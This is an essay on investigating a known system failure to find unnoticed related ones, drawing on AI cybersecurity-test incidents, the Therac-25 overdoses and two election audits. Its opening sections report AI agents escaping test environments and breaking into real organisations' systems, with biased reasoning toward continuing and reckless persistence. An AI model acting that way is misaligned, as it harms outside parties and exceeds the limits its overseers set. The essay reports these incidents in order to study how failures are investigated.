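# Investigating an AI system after a known failure to find others that went unnoticed

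## What a search for related failures is

A search for related failures starts from one known failure of a system and looks for others that nobody noticed when they happened. In July 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began one after its competitor OpenAI disclosed that OpenAI models had escaped from an isolated test and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. Six weeks later Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth, from January, which the first search had missed.

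Most of the vocabulary for such searches comes from computer engineering and nuclear safety and is older than AI agents. It needs some adapting because an AI model can behave differently each time it runs.

### Models, harnesses and transcripts

A language model is a very large set of numbers, adjusted during training, that a computer uses to continue a piece of text. Developers keep adjusting these numbers, so a name like "Claude" covers many versions. A version is one identifiable state of a model. Versions include checkpoints, which are snapshots that developers save during training and may never release. Of the four incidents that Anthropic reported, one involved an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 and another involved an internal research model. An investigator who looked only at products on sale would have missed both.

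A model on its own only produces text. A harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, instructions and an environment to work in. An agent is a model that can take many steps in a harness without human input between them. The tests at issue were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the agent had to break into a machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. An outside company, Irregular, ran the environments. Anthropic told the agent in its instructions that everything in them was simulated and that it had no internet access.

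Each run leaves a transcript, the stored record of inputs, outputs and actions. If the developer keeps the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts, the transcript includes that too. Investigators rely heavily on the chain of thought because it is often the only account of why an agent did something, but it is weak evidence. In July Anthropic concluded, largely from chains of thought, that its models had mistaken real systems for simulated ones. In September it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from the model's own statements alone, because models do not always write down everything that bears on their behaviour.

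The same input can also give different outputs. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. One different pick early on can lead to a different command and a different outcome. For example, the internal research model stopped its attack once it had worked out that its target was real, but when Anthropic restarted it from points in that same transcript, it kept attacking in most of the new runs. It may have stopped the first time by chance. An investigator therefore cannot clear a version because of one clean transcript, or dismiss a reported failure because it did not reappear on the first retry.

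### Faults, failures and incidents

In a simplified example based on these tests, a developer tells an agent that it has no internet access, but a wrong network setting gives it access. The agent cannot find its simulated target, comes across a real company's server, and breaks into that instead.

Computer engineers describe such a sequence with standard terms that go back to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004), which separates faults, errors and failures. Laprie's *Dependability and Resilience of Computing Systems* presents them as a chain in which a fault, once activated, produces an error, the error propagates and leads to a failure, and the failure can cause new faults. In the example, the wrong setting is the fault, and it may do no harm for hundreds of runs. It becomes active when the agent sends a request and a real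 server answers. The run is then in an erroneous state, because a real machine is in the place of a simulated one, and the break-in is the failure. In one of the real incidents, a failure also caused new faults. A Claude model published a malicious software package on a public registry, and 15 outside systems installed it, which introduced a fault into each of them.

In this report, a failure is any occasion on which a system did something it should not have done, whether or not anyone noticed. This is more useful here than the textbook definition in *Dependability foundations*, a set of teaching slides that builds on the 2004 paper, which says a system fails when it stops delivering the intended service. That definition works well for a pump, but an agent whose task is to break into a machine is in a sense still delivering its service when it breaks into the wrong one. The known fault is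 the defect or misbehaviour that came to light and started the investigation.

The scope of the search depends on what the known fault is, which can be harder to identify than it looks. In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to a failure of the harness and of operations than to a failure of the models. By September it had found two faults in the models as well. These were biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence selectively in favour of carrying on, and recklessness, in which it is ready to keep pursuing the task even when this could do harm. If the fault is a network setting, the investigator needs a list of environments with that setting, but if it is biased reasoning, every place where the same model works comes into question, including those where the network was sound.

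"Incident" is a looser word, and legal definitions of it vary. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" by harm that has occurred, such as a death or serious damage to property, whereas the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports, also includes events that nearly caused harm. If the agent in the example had probed the real server, found no way in and given up, there would be nothing to report under the EU definition. An investigator would still count that run as a failure, and a useful one, because it reveals the open connection as clearly as a successful break-in would.

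Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether repeats of one failure count as one incident or many. Anthropic grouped four runs that attacked the same company into a single incident, so its four incidents cover seven runs. This grouping is reasonable in a public notice, but anyone who wants to know how often a model fails has to count the runs.

A related failure is another failure that shares the known fault, its cause, or the weakness that let it go unnoticed. People tend to forget this last kind. Neither Anthropic nor the first two affected organisations it managed to reach had noticed the break-ins at the time. If nobody was reading the transcripts, an agent that destroyed files in a sealed environment would also have gone unnoticed, even though that failure had nothing to do with internet access.

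### Root cause, extent of condition and extent of cause

A root cause is the underlying condition whose removal would have prevented the failure. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees American reactors, has turned this into a test that an inspector can apply. Under the NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Program* (2022), a valid root cause generally meets four criteria:

- the problem would not have occurred without it;
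- the problem will not recur once the plant's operator corrects it;
- correcting it also prevents similar problems;
- it is specific enough for the operator to correct in practice.

The wrong network setting passes the first two for the environment that had it. It fails the third, because correcting that setting does not protect the next environment that somebody sets up badly. "Nobody checks the network paths of test environments before use" does better on all four. Anthropic listed careful validation of all internet access paths among the measures that could have prevented its incidents or made them less likely, but it did not call the lack of validation the root cause. The cause of the models' behavior is less settled. Anthropic searched its training for the source of the biased reasoning and found no single root cause.

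The NRC's *Supplemental Inspection Response to Action Matrix Column 2 (Regulatory Response) Inputs* (2026) lists common errors, including drawing the scope too narrowly, stopping at an intermediate cause, and renaming the effect and calling it a cause. Giving "the agent had unintended internet access" as a cause is an example of the last error.

After identifying a fault and its root cause, an investigator can ask how far each extends. The NRC defines extent of condition as the extent to which the actual condition exists in a plant's other processes, programmes, equipment or human performance. For AI systems, the investigator checks other copies, versions, environments and periods. In the example, the investigator asks which other test environments had the same open connection, for how long, and which models ran in them. Anthropic's fourth incident is a finding of this type. It involved an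 older model and occurred in an earlier month, in an environment from the same partner where internet access had also been left open by mistake.

Extent of cause concerns different defects that the same root cause has produced. If nobody checked the environments, they probably have other defects besides the open connection. Somebody may have left a working password on a test machine or switched off a log. A possible example from the real incidents is a test in which the fictional target company had the same name as an active website, and the agent went on to attack the real company. Comparing the invented names with registered domains would have caught this, but searching for open connections would not, because the name was a separate defect that would have existed even with the network sealed.

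The NRC gives an example with the same structure. Operators had misaligned a reactor's safety injection system, and the fire protection staff realised that their equipment, which had not failed, relied on the same tagging and alignment method.

The wording of the second definition has changed. The NRC's *Inspection for One or Two White Inputs in a Strategic Performance Area* (2003) referred to how far the root causes "have impacted" other parts of the plant, while the 2022 text refers to the potential for them to exist there. The newer wording is broader because it includes every unchecked environment, even those that turn out to be sound. A search for unnoticed failures needs a list of all these environments.

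Other practitioners use one term for both ideas. EFCOG's *Extent Of Condition Evaluations* (2006), a white paper by a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, uses "extent of condition" for the actual or potential presence of a problem anywhere else. Its example is a worker who misuses a respirator. The problem may be unique to one building if only that building has respirators, but it is probably general if the worker lacked training and people wear respirators all over the site. According to the paper, it sometimes takes a preliminary search to determine whether a problem is unique, which is a reason to distrust any early statement that a failure was isolated.

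### What sets the search apart from other inquiries

A search for related failures starts from a known failure and looks for others, whereas root-cause analysis looks for the reason the failure happened. The search can begin before the cause is known. EFCOG observes that in many situations causal analysis has to wait until the extent of the problem is clear. Anthropic could look for further runs with internet access without understanding its models' reasoning, because a public web address in a transcript is a visible sign whatever the explanation.

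A general audit checks a system against a standard, even if nothing has gone wrong. The NRC separates this kind of check from follow-up investigation by carrying out baseline inspections routinely and supplemental ones only after a finding or performance indicator crosses a significance threshold. In the running example, an auditor might confirm that every test environment has a document saying it is offline. An investigator who already knows that one of these documents was wrong would test whether the environments are actually offline.

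Developers test a model before release to learn what it might do. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, such tests cover the failures that somebody anticipated. Anthropic concedes that its pre-release auditing gave no warning of misbehaviour this severe, and that it had never tried a cybersecurity exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no intended solution within its scope. The incidents took place during pre-release tests, so the evidence had already been recorded. The testers were measuring how well the models could attack, and nobody asked until July whom they were attacking.

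Anthropic described its July review as a "blameless postmortem" and said that it would approach the fixes as if the responsibility were its alone. Avoiding blame is fair to the partner, and it can also help investigators find other failures. Another error on the NRC list is to call the violation of a requirement a cause. "The partner broke the rule against internet access" may settle who is liable, which matters, but it doesn't show which other environments are open to the internet. People who expect punishment also have a reason to keep quiet about failures that the investigator hasn't found yet.

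### What an investigator has to settle

An investigator first has to decide what counts as related. Paradies (2022), in *Extent of Cause … Extent of Condition*, attributes the misuse of both terms in the nuclear industry to misunderstandings of the word "similar". Defining similar as "the same wrong setting at the same partner" would leave few runs to check, but it would exclude an agent that got out by another route, as OpenAI's models did when they exploited a previously unknown software vulnerability.

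A look-back search is a search of existing records, most obviously the archive of transcripts, for past failures. Anthropic's first look-back search covered the runs in which the company believed that a model could have reached the internet. This carried some risk, because the known failure was itself a mistaken belief about internet access, and a similar mistake could have left relevant runs out of the search. Investigators can check for this with an independent record, which is evidence that the suspect system did not produce and cannot alter, such as an outside network log. If a failure left no record, the remaining option is to run the system again.

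A search's recall is the share of the failures present that it finds, and it matters most when the search finds none. Of the failures now known in Anthropic's tests, the first search found three of four incidents, or six of seven runs. These fractions are upper limits on its recall, because other failures may remain undiscovered. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models and is now independently investigating Anthropic's incidents, reported in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had produced no evidence of agents hacking third parties, and promised a fuller account. Until readers know what the scan covered and how many planted or known failures it would have caught, they cannot tell whether there were no such incidents or the scan missed them.

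A stopping rule is a condition, set in advance, under which the search may end. EFCOG recommends matching the effort to the potential harm and the cost, which is sensible but still lets people stop when they are tired or a deadline is near. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting and published within a week, and it attributes the limits of that scan partly to its wish to disclose quickly. A rule tied to the publication date would have ended Anthropic's search with three incidents, while a rule that required accounting for every environment the partner ever supplied would have kept it open until somebody found the missing transcripts.

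## Why one known fault is evidence of others

A wide search can occupy a team for weeks, so an investigator needs some reason to expect that it will find anything. The argument for searching has four premises:

- the checks that passed the known fault could have passed others;
- one cause can produce several defects;
- failures that nobody noticed look like normal operation;
- repairing one defect leaves the others in place.

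One known fault is a reason to expect others, because the weak checks that missed it could have missed more, and its cause could have produced more. Those faults would probably still be present because they can look like normal operation, and repairing the known fault may not fix them. This doesn't prove that a second fault exists, and any of these premises may be false in a particular case.

### What the known fault reveals about the checks

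Developers review and test a system before people rely on it, so a fault that turns up in use got past those checks. If the checks have a blind spot, they miss every fault in it. In the earlier example of unchecked test environments, they would miss every open internet connection.

But good checks also miss faults sometimes, so the known fault may be the only one. How strong it is as evidence against the process that produced it depends on what the investigator already knew about that process. A calculation with invented numbers illustrates this.

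Suppose half of all systems come from a careful process that leaves an average of 0.1 serious faults per system, and half from a weak process that leaves an average of 2. Suppose also that the number of faults for each process follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of events that occur independently at a fixed average rate. Before anyone finds a fault, the expected number in a system of unknown origin is 1.05, the average of 0.1 and 2.

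Then somebody finds a fault. Under a Poisson distribution with average m, the probability of at least one fault is 1 − e^(−m), which is about 0.095 for the careful process and 0.865 for the weak one. Since the two were equally common, the probability that this system came from the weak process is 0.865 / (0.865 + 0.095), or about 0.90. The overall probability of at least one fault is 0.48, so the expected total in a system with at least one is 1.05 / 0.48, or about 2.19. Subtracting the known fault leaves about 1.19 undiscovered faults, more than the 1.05 expected before any were found.

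The rise comes from the investigator's uncertainty about whether the process was weak. If the investigator had already known that it was, the expected number of further faults would have fallen from 2 to 2 / 0.865 − 1, or about 1.31. The investigator would have learned nothing about the process from the discovery, and there would have been one fewer fault left to find.

How the fault came to light also affects the estimate. The calculation assumes only that the system has at least one fault. If each fault instead has the same small, independent chance of surfacing, systems with many faults come to an investigator's attention more often. The probability that the process is weak then rises to about 0.95, and the expected number of further faults rises to about 1.91. An investigator who already knew that the process was weak would expect about 2 more, so finding the fault still raises the estimate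 only if the investigator was uncertain about the process.

The same numbers give the objection some support. In the original calculation, the probability that the known fault is the only one is about 0.38, so a developer who calls it isolated may well be right. Weak processes may also be rarer than the example assumes. If only one system in twenty came from a weak process, the expected number would start at about 0.2 and rise to about 0.46 after the discovery. A developer who claims that a fault is isolated needs evidence about the process, such as records of the relevant check catching similar faults elsewhere, and repairing the fault doesn't provide that evidence.

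### The Therac-25 accidents

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL). Clinics in the US and Canada installed eleven. Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients are known to have received massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reconstructed what happened from lawsuits, correspondence and regulators' files.

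The Therac-25 could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam for each, and in a third position it held a mirror that let staff aim with ordinary light. If the turntable was in the wrong position for the beam, the patient could receive a concentrated beam. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. AECL relied more on software in the Therac-25, yet its March 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors, so it could not have revealed any software fault.

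After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, AECL could not reproduce the malfunction. It suspected one of the small switches that reported the turntable's position, changed the design to tolerate a failed switch, and told hospitals that its analysis showed an improvement of at least five orders of magnitude. But it admitted to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices, that it could only suspect the cause.

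That December a patient in Yakima, Washington, developed a striped burn after treatment on a machine with the new design. The staff considered chemotherapy as a cause and even X-rayed her heating pad to compare its wires with the stripes. They later said they had not believed she could have been overdosed, because of AECL's figure. The repair had not protected her, and the staff's confidence in it made her injury harder to recognise.

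Two overdoses in Tyler, Texas, in March and April 1986 finally led to the discovery of a software fault. After the first, AECL's engineers tested the machine for a day, could not reproduce the error message, and suggested an electrical problem. An independent firm found no such problem, and the clinic put the machine back into service on 7 April. The second overdose happened four days later. Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, worked with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed, and they found that the fault depended on typing speed. If an operator entered X-ray mode by mistake and corrected it to electrons within about eight seconds, while the machine was setting its magnets, the correction appeared on the screen and moved the turntable, but another part of the program did not register the change and kept the X-ray settings for the beam.

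AECL told hospitals to disable the key that moved the cursor back for editing. On 17 January 1987 another patient in Yakima received perhaps 8,000 to 10,000 rads instead of the prescribed 86 because of a different fault, and died in April. The program checked the turntable only when a certain number was not zero. A setup routine added one to that number on every pass, but the number was stored in a single byte, which cannot hold more than 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the check. The operator apparently pressed "set" at that moment, and the beam came on with the mirror still in its path.

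These two faults are good evidence that one cause can produce several defects. In both, separate tasks in the program shared variables without proper synchronisation, and the machine had no independent hardware to stop the beam when this went wrong. The FDA then identified two more hazardous features. Some editing keys could start the beam at the wrong moment, and a very low prescribed dose could call up a default value without the operator knowing. In June 1987 a new safety analysis found four potentially hazardous subsystems that the fourth revision of AECL's repair plan did not cover.

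Leveson and Turner conclude that fixing each software flaw as it was found did not solve the machine's safety problems, and they warn that "there will always be another bug". If that is literally true, no search could ever finish, so the warning is a better argument for protection that works whatever faults remain than for searching. AECL's final plan included a circuit, independent of the software, that would shut off the beam after a single excessive pulse. An FDA official wrote that he could not be certain all the software problems had been found, but was confident the new safety features would prevent catastrophic consequences.

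### Failures that look like normal operation

After the Tyler accidents, Frank Borger, a physicist at a radiation therapy centre in Chicago, looked for the same fault in the older Therac-20. Security researchers call this kind of search variant analysis. He could not reproduce the error at first, but he noticed that the machine blew fuses and tripped breakers whenever a new class of students started using it. Leveson and Turner describe how he traced these failures to the students' unusual ways of editing, and then to the same bug. Nobody was hurt because the hardware had stopped the beam each time. The failures had occurred ever since the centre acquired the machine, but until then they had seemed only a nuisance.

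Therac-25 operators were also used to malfunctions. A therapist at one clinic reported an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days. When failures are this common, a dangerous one doesn't stand out, particularly when the display shows too low a dose, as it did in Tyler.

Faults in language models are similarly hard to detect because the models' answers vary anyway. In early August 2025, users of Claude began to complain that its answers had got worse. Anthropic could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback, according to its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025). The company opened an investigation in late August and found three separate faults in the systems that run the models.

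| Fault | Introduced | Effect | First fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing error | 5 August | Some Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 4 September |
| Wrong setting on servers using one type of chip | 25 August | Stray characters, such as Thai in an English answer, or obvious errors in code | 2 September |
| Bug in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips | 25 or 26 August (the account gives both) | The most probable next word sometimes dropped out of consideration | 4 September |

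The routing error initially affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread traffic across servers increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour two days later. Complaints rose sharply on the 29th, but the company did not immediately connect them with such an ordinary change. The error affected some users repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first.

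The overlap delayed diagnosis because each fault produced different symptoms on different platforms at different rates, so the reports did not point to any single cause. Anthropic's own evaluations did not detect the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Repairing the routing error would have left the compiler bug in place. Anthropic rolled that bug back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September, but for Opus 3 only on 12 September, the day its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), added Opus 3 to the list of affected models.

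An earlier repair can also hide a fault, as happened with the compiler bug. In December 2024 Anthropic found that its software occasionally dropped the most probable word, and added a workaround. In August 2025 engineers removed the workaround because they believed they had fixed the root cause. Removing it exposed a deeper bug that it had been masking by accident, in a fast approximate method for finding the most probable words. This bug appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated factors, including whether debugging tools were on.

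These three faults had different immediate causes, so they are weaker evidence than the Therac-25 that one cause can produce several defects. They are good evidence that checks that miss one fault can miss others, since the same evaluations failed to catch all three. Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations, but its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a similar episode in the spring of 2026, involving its coding agent. Three separate changes had again caused the complaints, although one was a deliberate trade-off between speed and quality. Another was a bug that repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning. It had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of tests and use by the company's own staff, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce.

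### Hindsight and delay

Once people know about a cluster of faults, they can easily read every earlier oddity as part of it. An FDA official thought that the Hamilton overdose was probably the same failure as the one in Yakima in 1987. Leveson and Turner treat this as speculation and say that nobody can determine which software errors, if any, caused three of the six accidents. The Therac-25 is also a selected example, because a machine with six accidents attracts a long investigation, while one whose only fault was quickly fixed is soon forgotten. The case therefore proves that faults can cluster, but it doesn't show how often they do.

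Similar symptoms also don't establish a common-cause failure, meaning several failures from one shared source. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints about Codex, its coding agent, including answers that switched language mid-sentence. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) traces the switching to a bug in how OpenAI constrained the model's output. Claude users had seen foreign characters only weeks earlier, but those came from a server setting.

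The Codex team guarded against seeing false patterns by writing down possible causes and testing each one. It found several small problems, including slightly worse results on some older hardware, but no single large fault. It also found that web search and two months of prompt changes had not caused a decline, and that two extra newline characters in the model's input were harmless. An investigator who reports only the suspicions that proved correct makes the pattern look stronger than it is.

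A dedicated group spent a full working week on the investigation, and engineers reviewed more than 100 code changes in one component. They may still have missed something. Fitch, a Codex user, says that a fault released on 1 October slowed some tools by removing settings they needed, and that it remained after the investigation, until January 2026.

Searching for other faults can delay a repair that people need now, which is the best reason to keep the search narrow at first. AECL proposed a software-independent shutdown circuit in June 1986, as part of its first repair plan. Over the following months, the FDA repeatedly asked for missing details and a test plan, and AECL's answers were often incomplete. The January 1987 overdose happened before the changes reached the Yakima machine, and an AECL manager later said the changes would have prevented it.

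The FDA had good reason to ask, since more faults turned up. Letting treatment continue in the meantime, with little protection beyond a disabled key, was a mistake. In February 1987 the FDA had AECL tell hospitals to stop routine use of the machine, and that advice stood until August. An investigator can do the same at the start, by taking the system out of service or restricting what it can do, so that people aren't exposed to the remaining faults during the search.

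## How investigators have examined election equipment

The Therac-25's display could show far too low a dose after an overdose, so investigators had to work partly from patients' injuries. Election investigators often have better evidence. Where voters mark paper ballots and a scanner counts them, officials keep the ballots, and other people can recount them without the scanner. Investigations in Michigan and New Hampshire relied on such ballots, and one in New Jersey began after a resident asked to see the figures. A private investigation in Michigan reported deliberate faults that did not exist.

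### Counting without trusting the machine

No method of counting votes is infallible (Appel and Stark, 2020), so it matters whether anyone can detect a wrong count. Rivest and Wack (2006) use the term "software-independent" for a voting system in which a hidden bug, or tampering with the program, can never alter the result without leaving some detectable sign. The software in such a system may be wrong, as long as a wrong outcome leaves evidence that somebody could find.

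A touchscreen machine with no paper fails the test. Its software writes the only record of the votes, so a recount repeats the same number. Rivest (2008), in *On the notion of ‘software independence’ in voting systems*, gives optical scanning of paper ballots as an example that passes. The voter marks the ballot before the scanner reads it, so the ballot is an independent record. An investigator can find the net error for each candidate by subtracting the machine's total from a hand count, without knowing anything about the program.

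People make mistakes when they count ballots by hand, and they sometimes accept a faint mark that a scanner would ignore, so small differences between the hand count and the machine count are normal. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the totals. The comparison only works if the set of ballots is complete and nobody has tampered with it, so investigators have to confirm this before using the ballots to judge the machine.

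### Antrim County, Michigan

At 4:09 a.m. on 4 November 2020, election staff in Antrim County produced results showing Joe Biden ahead of Donald Trump, 7,769 votes to 4,509. The county received reports of errors about four hours later. The final result was 9,748 votes for Trump and 5,960 for Biden. The county restated its figures four times in three weeks before it had also corrected the other contests.

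Michigan's secretary of state and attorney general asked J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan to find out what had caused the errors, whether anyone had attacked the system, whether the county had corrected everything and whether other places could have the same problem. *Analysis of the Antrim County, Michigan November 2020 Election Incident* (Halderman, 2021) lists the material he examined, which included a copy of the hard drive from the county's election computer and copies of the memory cards from its 18 scanners. He published a digital fingerprint of each copy so others could confirm they had the same data.

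The county's software numbered every choice on every ballot, continuing from one township to the next in alphabetical order. In October, after staff had copied the ballot layouts to the memory cards, the county corrected three ballots. One correction, in Central Lake, added a write-in line to a school board contest. This added one to the number of every later choice on that ballot and of every choice in townships later in the alphabet. Staff loaded the new layouts into the central computer but updated only two of the 18 scanners.

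The scanners stored votes as numbers, without the candidates' names. In one of Halderman's examples, a scanner recorded a vote for Trump as number 970, and the central computer, using the new layout, read 970 as a vote for Biden. Votes for the Libertarian candidate, Jo Jorgensen, became votes for Trump. Most votes for Biden, the first name on the list, were lost because their number now belonged to a different contest. The software did not check whether the layouts matched, and it reported that these cards had loaded successfully.

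Halderman (2022), in *The Antrim County 2020 Election Incident*, tested this explanation by recreating the wrong results with it. He started from the final figures, moved each candidate's votes up one place in the affected precincts, and came within 13 votes of the first totals for Biden and Trump. He then wrote a program to count the records on the cards without the county's software. It gave the correct presidential result for every card that still held data when he used the layout each scanner had used, and it reproduced the wrong results from election night when he used the new layout. Because he could produce or remove the error by changing the layout, this is much better evidence of a cause than finding a defect that might explain the error.

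The county had corrected its figures from the paper tapes on which each scanner printed its totals. Halderman checked the tapes too and found that a few were wrong. Some absentee voters had received ballots before the October corrections and sent in the old version, which the scanners could not distinguish from the new one. In Central Lake, which had rescanned its ballots with the new layout, the scanner recorded 10 write-in votes on the first blank line of the school board contest, 4 on the second and 74 on the third, although voters normally fill the first line first. Halderman worked out that the old ballots had a dark heading where the new ones had the third oval, and the scanner had counted the heading as a vote. He concluded that at least 70 people had probably used old ballots.

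The final results still contain several errors.

| Place and contest | What went wrong | Votes or ballots affected | Could it have changed the outcome? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warner, school funding | The scanner's layout lacked the contest | 0 to 3 votes | No |
| Mancelona Village, trustee | Some voters may have used ballots that left out a candidate | Unknown | Unlikely, because the margin was large |
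| Central Lake Village, school board and a state proposal | The scanner read old ballots with the new layout | About 70 ballots | Unlikely for the board, impossible for the proposal |
| Central Lake Village, marijuana shop | Three ballots from Central Lake were missing from the second scan | 3 ballots, including one marked "No" | Yes |

The last error arose when Central Lake rescanned its ballots to correct the school board contest. The scanner counted 1,494 ballots the first time but 1,491 the second. A proposal to allow a marijuana shop in the village failed on a tie in the first count but passed by one vote in the second. Halderman recovered the scanner's record of the missing ballots and found the missing "No" vote on one of them. He could not establish whether election workers had properly excluded these ballots or just forgotten to scan them. Nobody requested a recount in time, so the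 result stands.

The state's hand count in December could not have settled this, because it covered only the presidential contest, where it changed no candidate's total by more than 12 votes. Investigators who stopped after explaining the famous error would have been right about the presidency but missed the one contest that the county may have decided wrongly.

People also missed several chances to catch the first error. Workers in two townships had wiped their memory cards after printing the tapes, so county staff had to type those results in by hand. The same thing had happened in August. When Warner's card would not load because of the layout change, staff typed in its results too and carried on. Like the Therac-25's operators, they were used to a warning that usually meant nothing serious.

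Halderman thought the problem was unlikely to have occurred widely, because it required late changes to ballots and a failure to update the scanners. This is plausible, but he had examined data only from Antrim. To find out how widely it occurred, someone would have to list the counties that used the same software and changed ballots late, then compare the layouts on their cards and computers. He did recommend that other suppliers check whether their equipment could make similar errors.

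### A false finding from the same data

Shortly after the election, a state court allowed a private company, Allied Security Operations Group (ASOG), to examine Antrim's election computer. In ASOG's December 2020 report, Russell Ramsland claimed that the voting system was "intentionally and purposefully designed with inherent errors" to create fraud. President Trump cited the report repeatedly, and it became the basis for a draft executive order to seize voting machines.

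Ramsland theorized that the scanners generated errors so that an operator would have to review the ballots on a screen and could change votes there unnoticed. As evidence, he cited an error rate of 68% in Central Lake, where he had counted 10,667 of the 15,676 lines in the scanner's log as errors. But a single ballot can produce anything from two lines to dozens, many of them harmless, so the 68% does not measure the share of ballots with errors. He also treated 1,222 ballots as rejected because the log listed them as "reversed". Halderman explains that this meant only that the scanner had fed the paper back out, which happens often and does no harm.

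The theory also required on-screen review to have taken place. Antrim had never bought that feature, and its scanners were not set to save the images an operator would have needed, so an investigator should have expected to find no records of it. When Ramsland found none, he concluded that somebody had removed them.

Some of what he reported was true. The computer had gone at least two years without security updates, staff shared one account with full control over it, and the computer's security log went back only to the day after the election. Halderman confirmed all this and called for changes. The log deleted its oldest entries when it reached its size limit, which accounts for the missing days. The other weaknesses would have made it easier for someone to alter the results, but they are not evidence that anyone did.

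Ramsland and Halderman were both outsiders working from the same data, so neither independence nor access explains why only Halderman was right. Halderman found out what the log messages meant in this particular software before drawing conclusions from them. He also worked out what each explanation implied about records the computer could not alter. If an operator had changed votes on a screen, the final results should have differed from the tapes the scanners had already printed. They matched in essentially all cases, and the hand count confirmed the presidential totals.

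State officials chose Halderman after they had already blamed human error. That is a fair reason to check his work, and others with the same files can do so. He also reported mistakes by county staff, township workers and the board that certified the results, which would be unlikely in a cover-up. The Michigan Senate Oversight Committee, which had a Republican chair, also attributed the error to a human mistake in its *Report on the November 2020 Election in Michigan*. It called claims that someone manipulated Antrim's votes "indefensible", according to the news outlet Bridge Michigan.

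Michigan's attorney general and secretary of state wanted people to see how little evidence ASOG's report contained, so they did not object to its release (State of Michigan, *Plaintiff's report in Antrim County election lawsuit demonstrates lack of credible evidence*). Publication makes a rebuttal possible, but it may come too late. Halderman's report appeared in late March 2021, more than three months after ASOG's.

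Precision is the share of reported failures that are real, so unlike recall, it accounts for false findings. An investigator could achieve perfect recall by reporting every strange line in a log, but nobody would know which reports to act on. Investigators can address this by looking for a harmless explanation of each oddity before calling it a failure, and by publishing enough detail for a critic to test the result.

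### Windham, New Hampshire

The town of Windham elects four members to New Hampshire's House of Representatives. In the machine count in November 2020, Republicans won all four seats, and Kristi St. Laurent, a Democrat, finished 24 votes behind the fourth. She asked for a recount, in which each Republican gained about 300 votes and she lost 99.

The legislature responded with a law requiring an audit and a public report. State officials named one investigator, the town named another, and those two chose a third. The three investigators had the ballots, the town's four scanners and the memory cards, according to their *New Hampshire SB 43 Forensic Audit Report* (Hursti, Lindeman and Stark, 2021). They did not have the scanners' source code, the human-readable form of the program, and they did not attempt a full security review.

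They could still examine the program on the machines' chips. It was identical on all four scanners and on a reference machine that the state had never used in an election, and they found no malicious code. This made tampering in Windham less likely, but identical programs can all contain the same mistake. The ballots were better evidence of whether the count was right. Teams of five counted them by hand on camera, and every candidate's total came within two votes of the recount, so the machine count had been wrong.

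Some observers had suspected that officials counted some ballots twice in the recount, which did not track the number of ballots. The audit found 10,004 ballots, two fewer than the official figure. The investigators never explained this difference, but two ballots could not account for 300 votes. The investigators also considered badly marked ballots, which probably explained differences of about 20 votes in other contests. They examined samples of the paper under a microscope and found no signs of forgery.

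Each counting team included a person who wrote down anything unusual about a ballot. More than 1,600 of these notes mentioned a fold through one of the ovals that voters fill in, and most of those folds ran through St. Laurent's oval. The town clerk explained that her staff had struggled to keep up with requests for absentee ballots and had used a folding machine leased for motor vehicle forms. The ballots had grooves showing where to fold them, but the machine folded them elsewhere.

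If a scanner mistook the fold for a filled oval, a ballot with votes for all four Republicans appeared to have five votes, one more than allowed, so the scanner counted none of them. On a ballot with fewer than four votes, the fold could add a vote for St. Laurent. The same fault could therefore explain both why the Republicans had lost votes and why she had gained them.

The investigators tested this with 300 new ballots, half of which they folded on the same machine. Both scanners they tried counted every flat ballot correctly. When they fed the folded ballots in the usual direction through the scanner that had handled most absentee ballots, the fold cancelled the votes on 46 of 75 ballots marked for four Republicans. It also added a false vote for St. Laurent on 24 of 75 ballots marked for one candidate. The combined error rate was about 47%.

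To show that there were enough folded ballots to explain the discrepancy in full, they then used software to search images of the real ballots and checked by eye every fold it reported. They found at least 599 ballots on which a fold could have cancelled votes for Republicans and 255 on which one could have added a vote for St. Laurent. To produce the changes in the recount, the scanners would have had to misread about 46% of the first group and 47% of the second. The close match is partly luck, because the team could not reproduce exactly how staff had flattened the ballots or how mailing had affected them, and the rate in the tests ranged from 20% to 72%. But the experiment did show that the fault was large enough to account for the whole discrepancy.

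The investigators also estimated how many folds their software had missed. They checked 300 randomly chosen images in which it had found no fold through an oval, and one had such a fold. This suggests that the software missed about 30 such images in total, although the sample was so small that the true number could have been over 100. Few investigators check the material their search has cleared, although it is one of the most useful things they can do.

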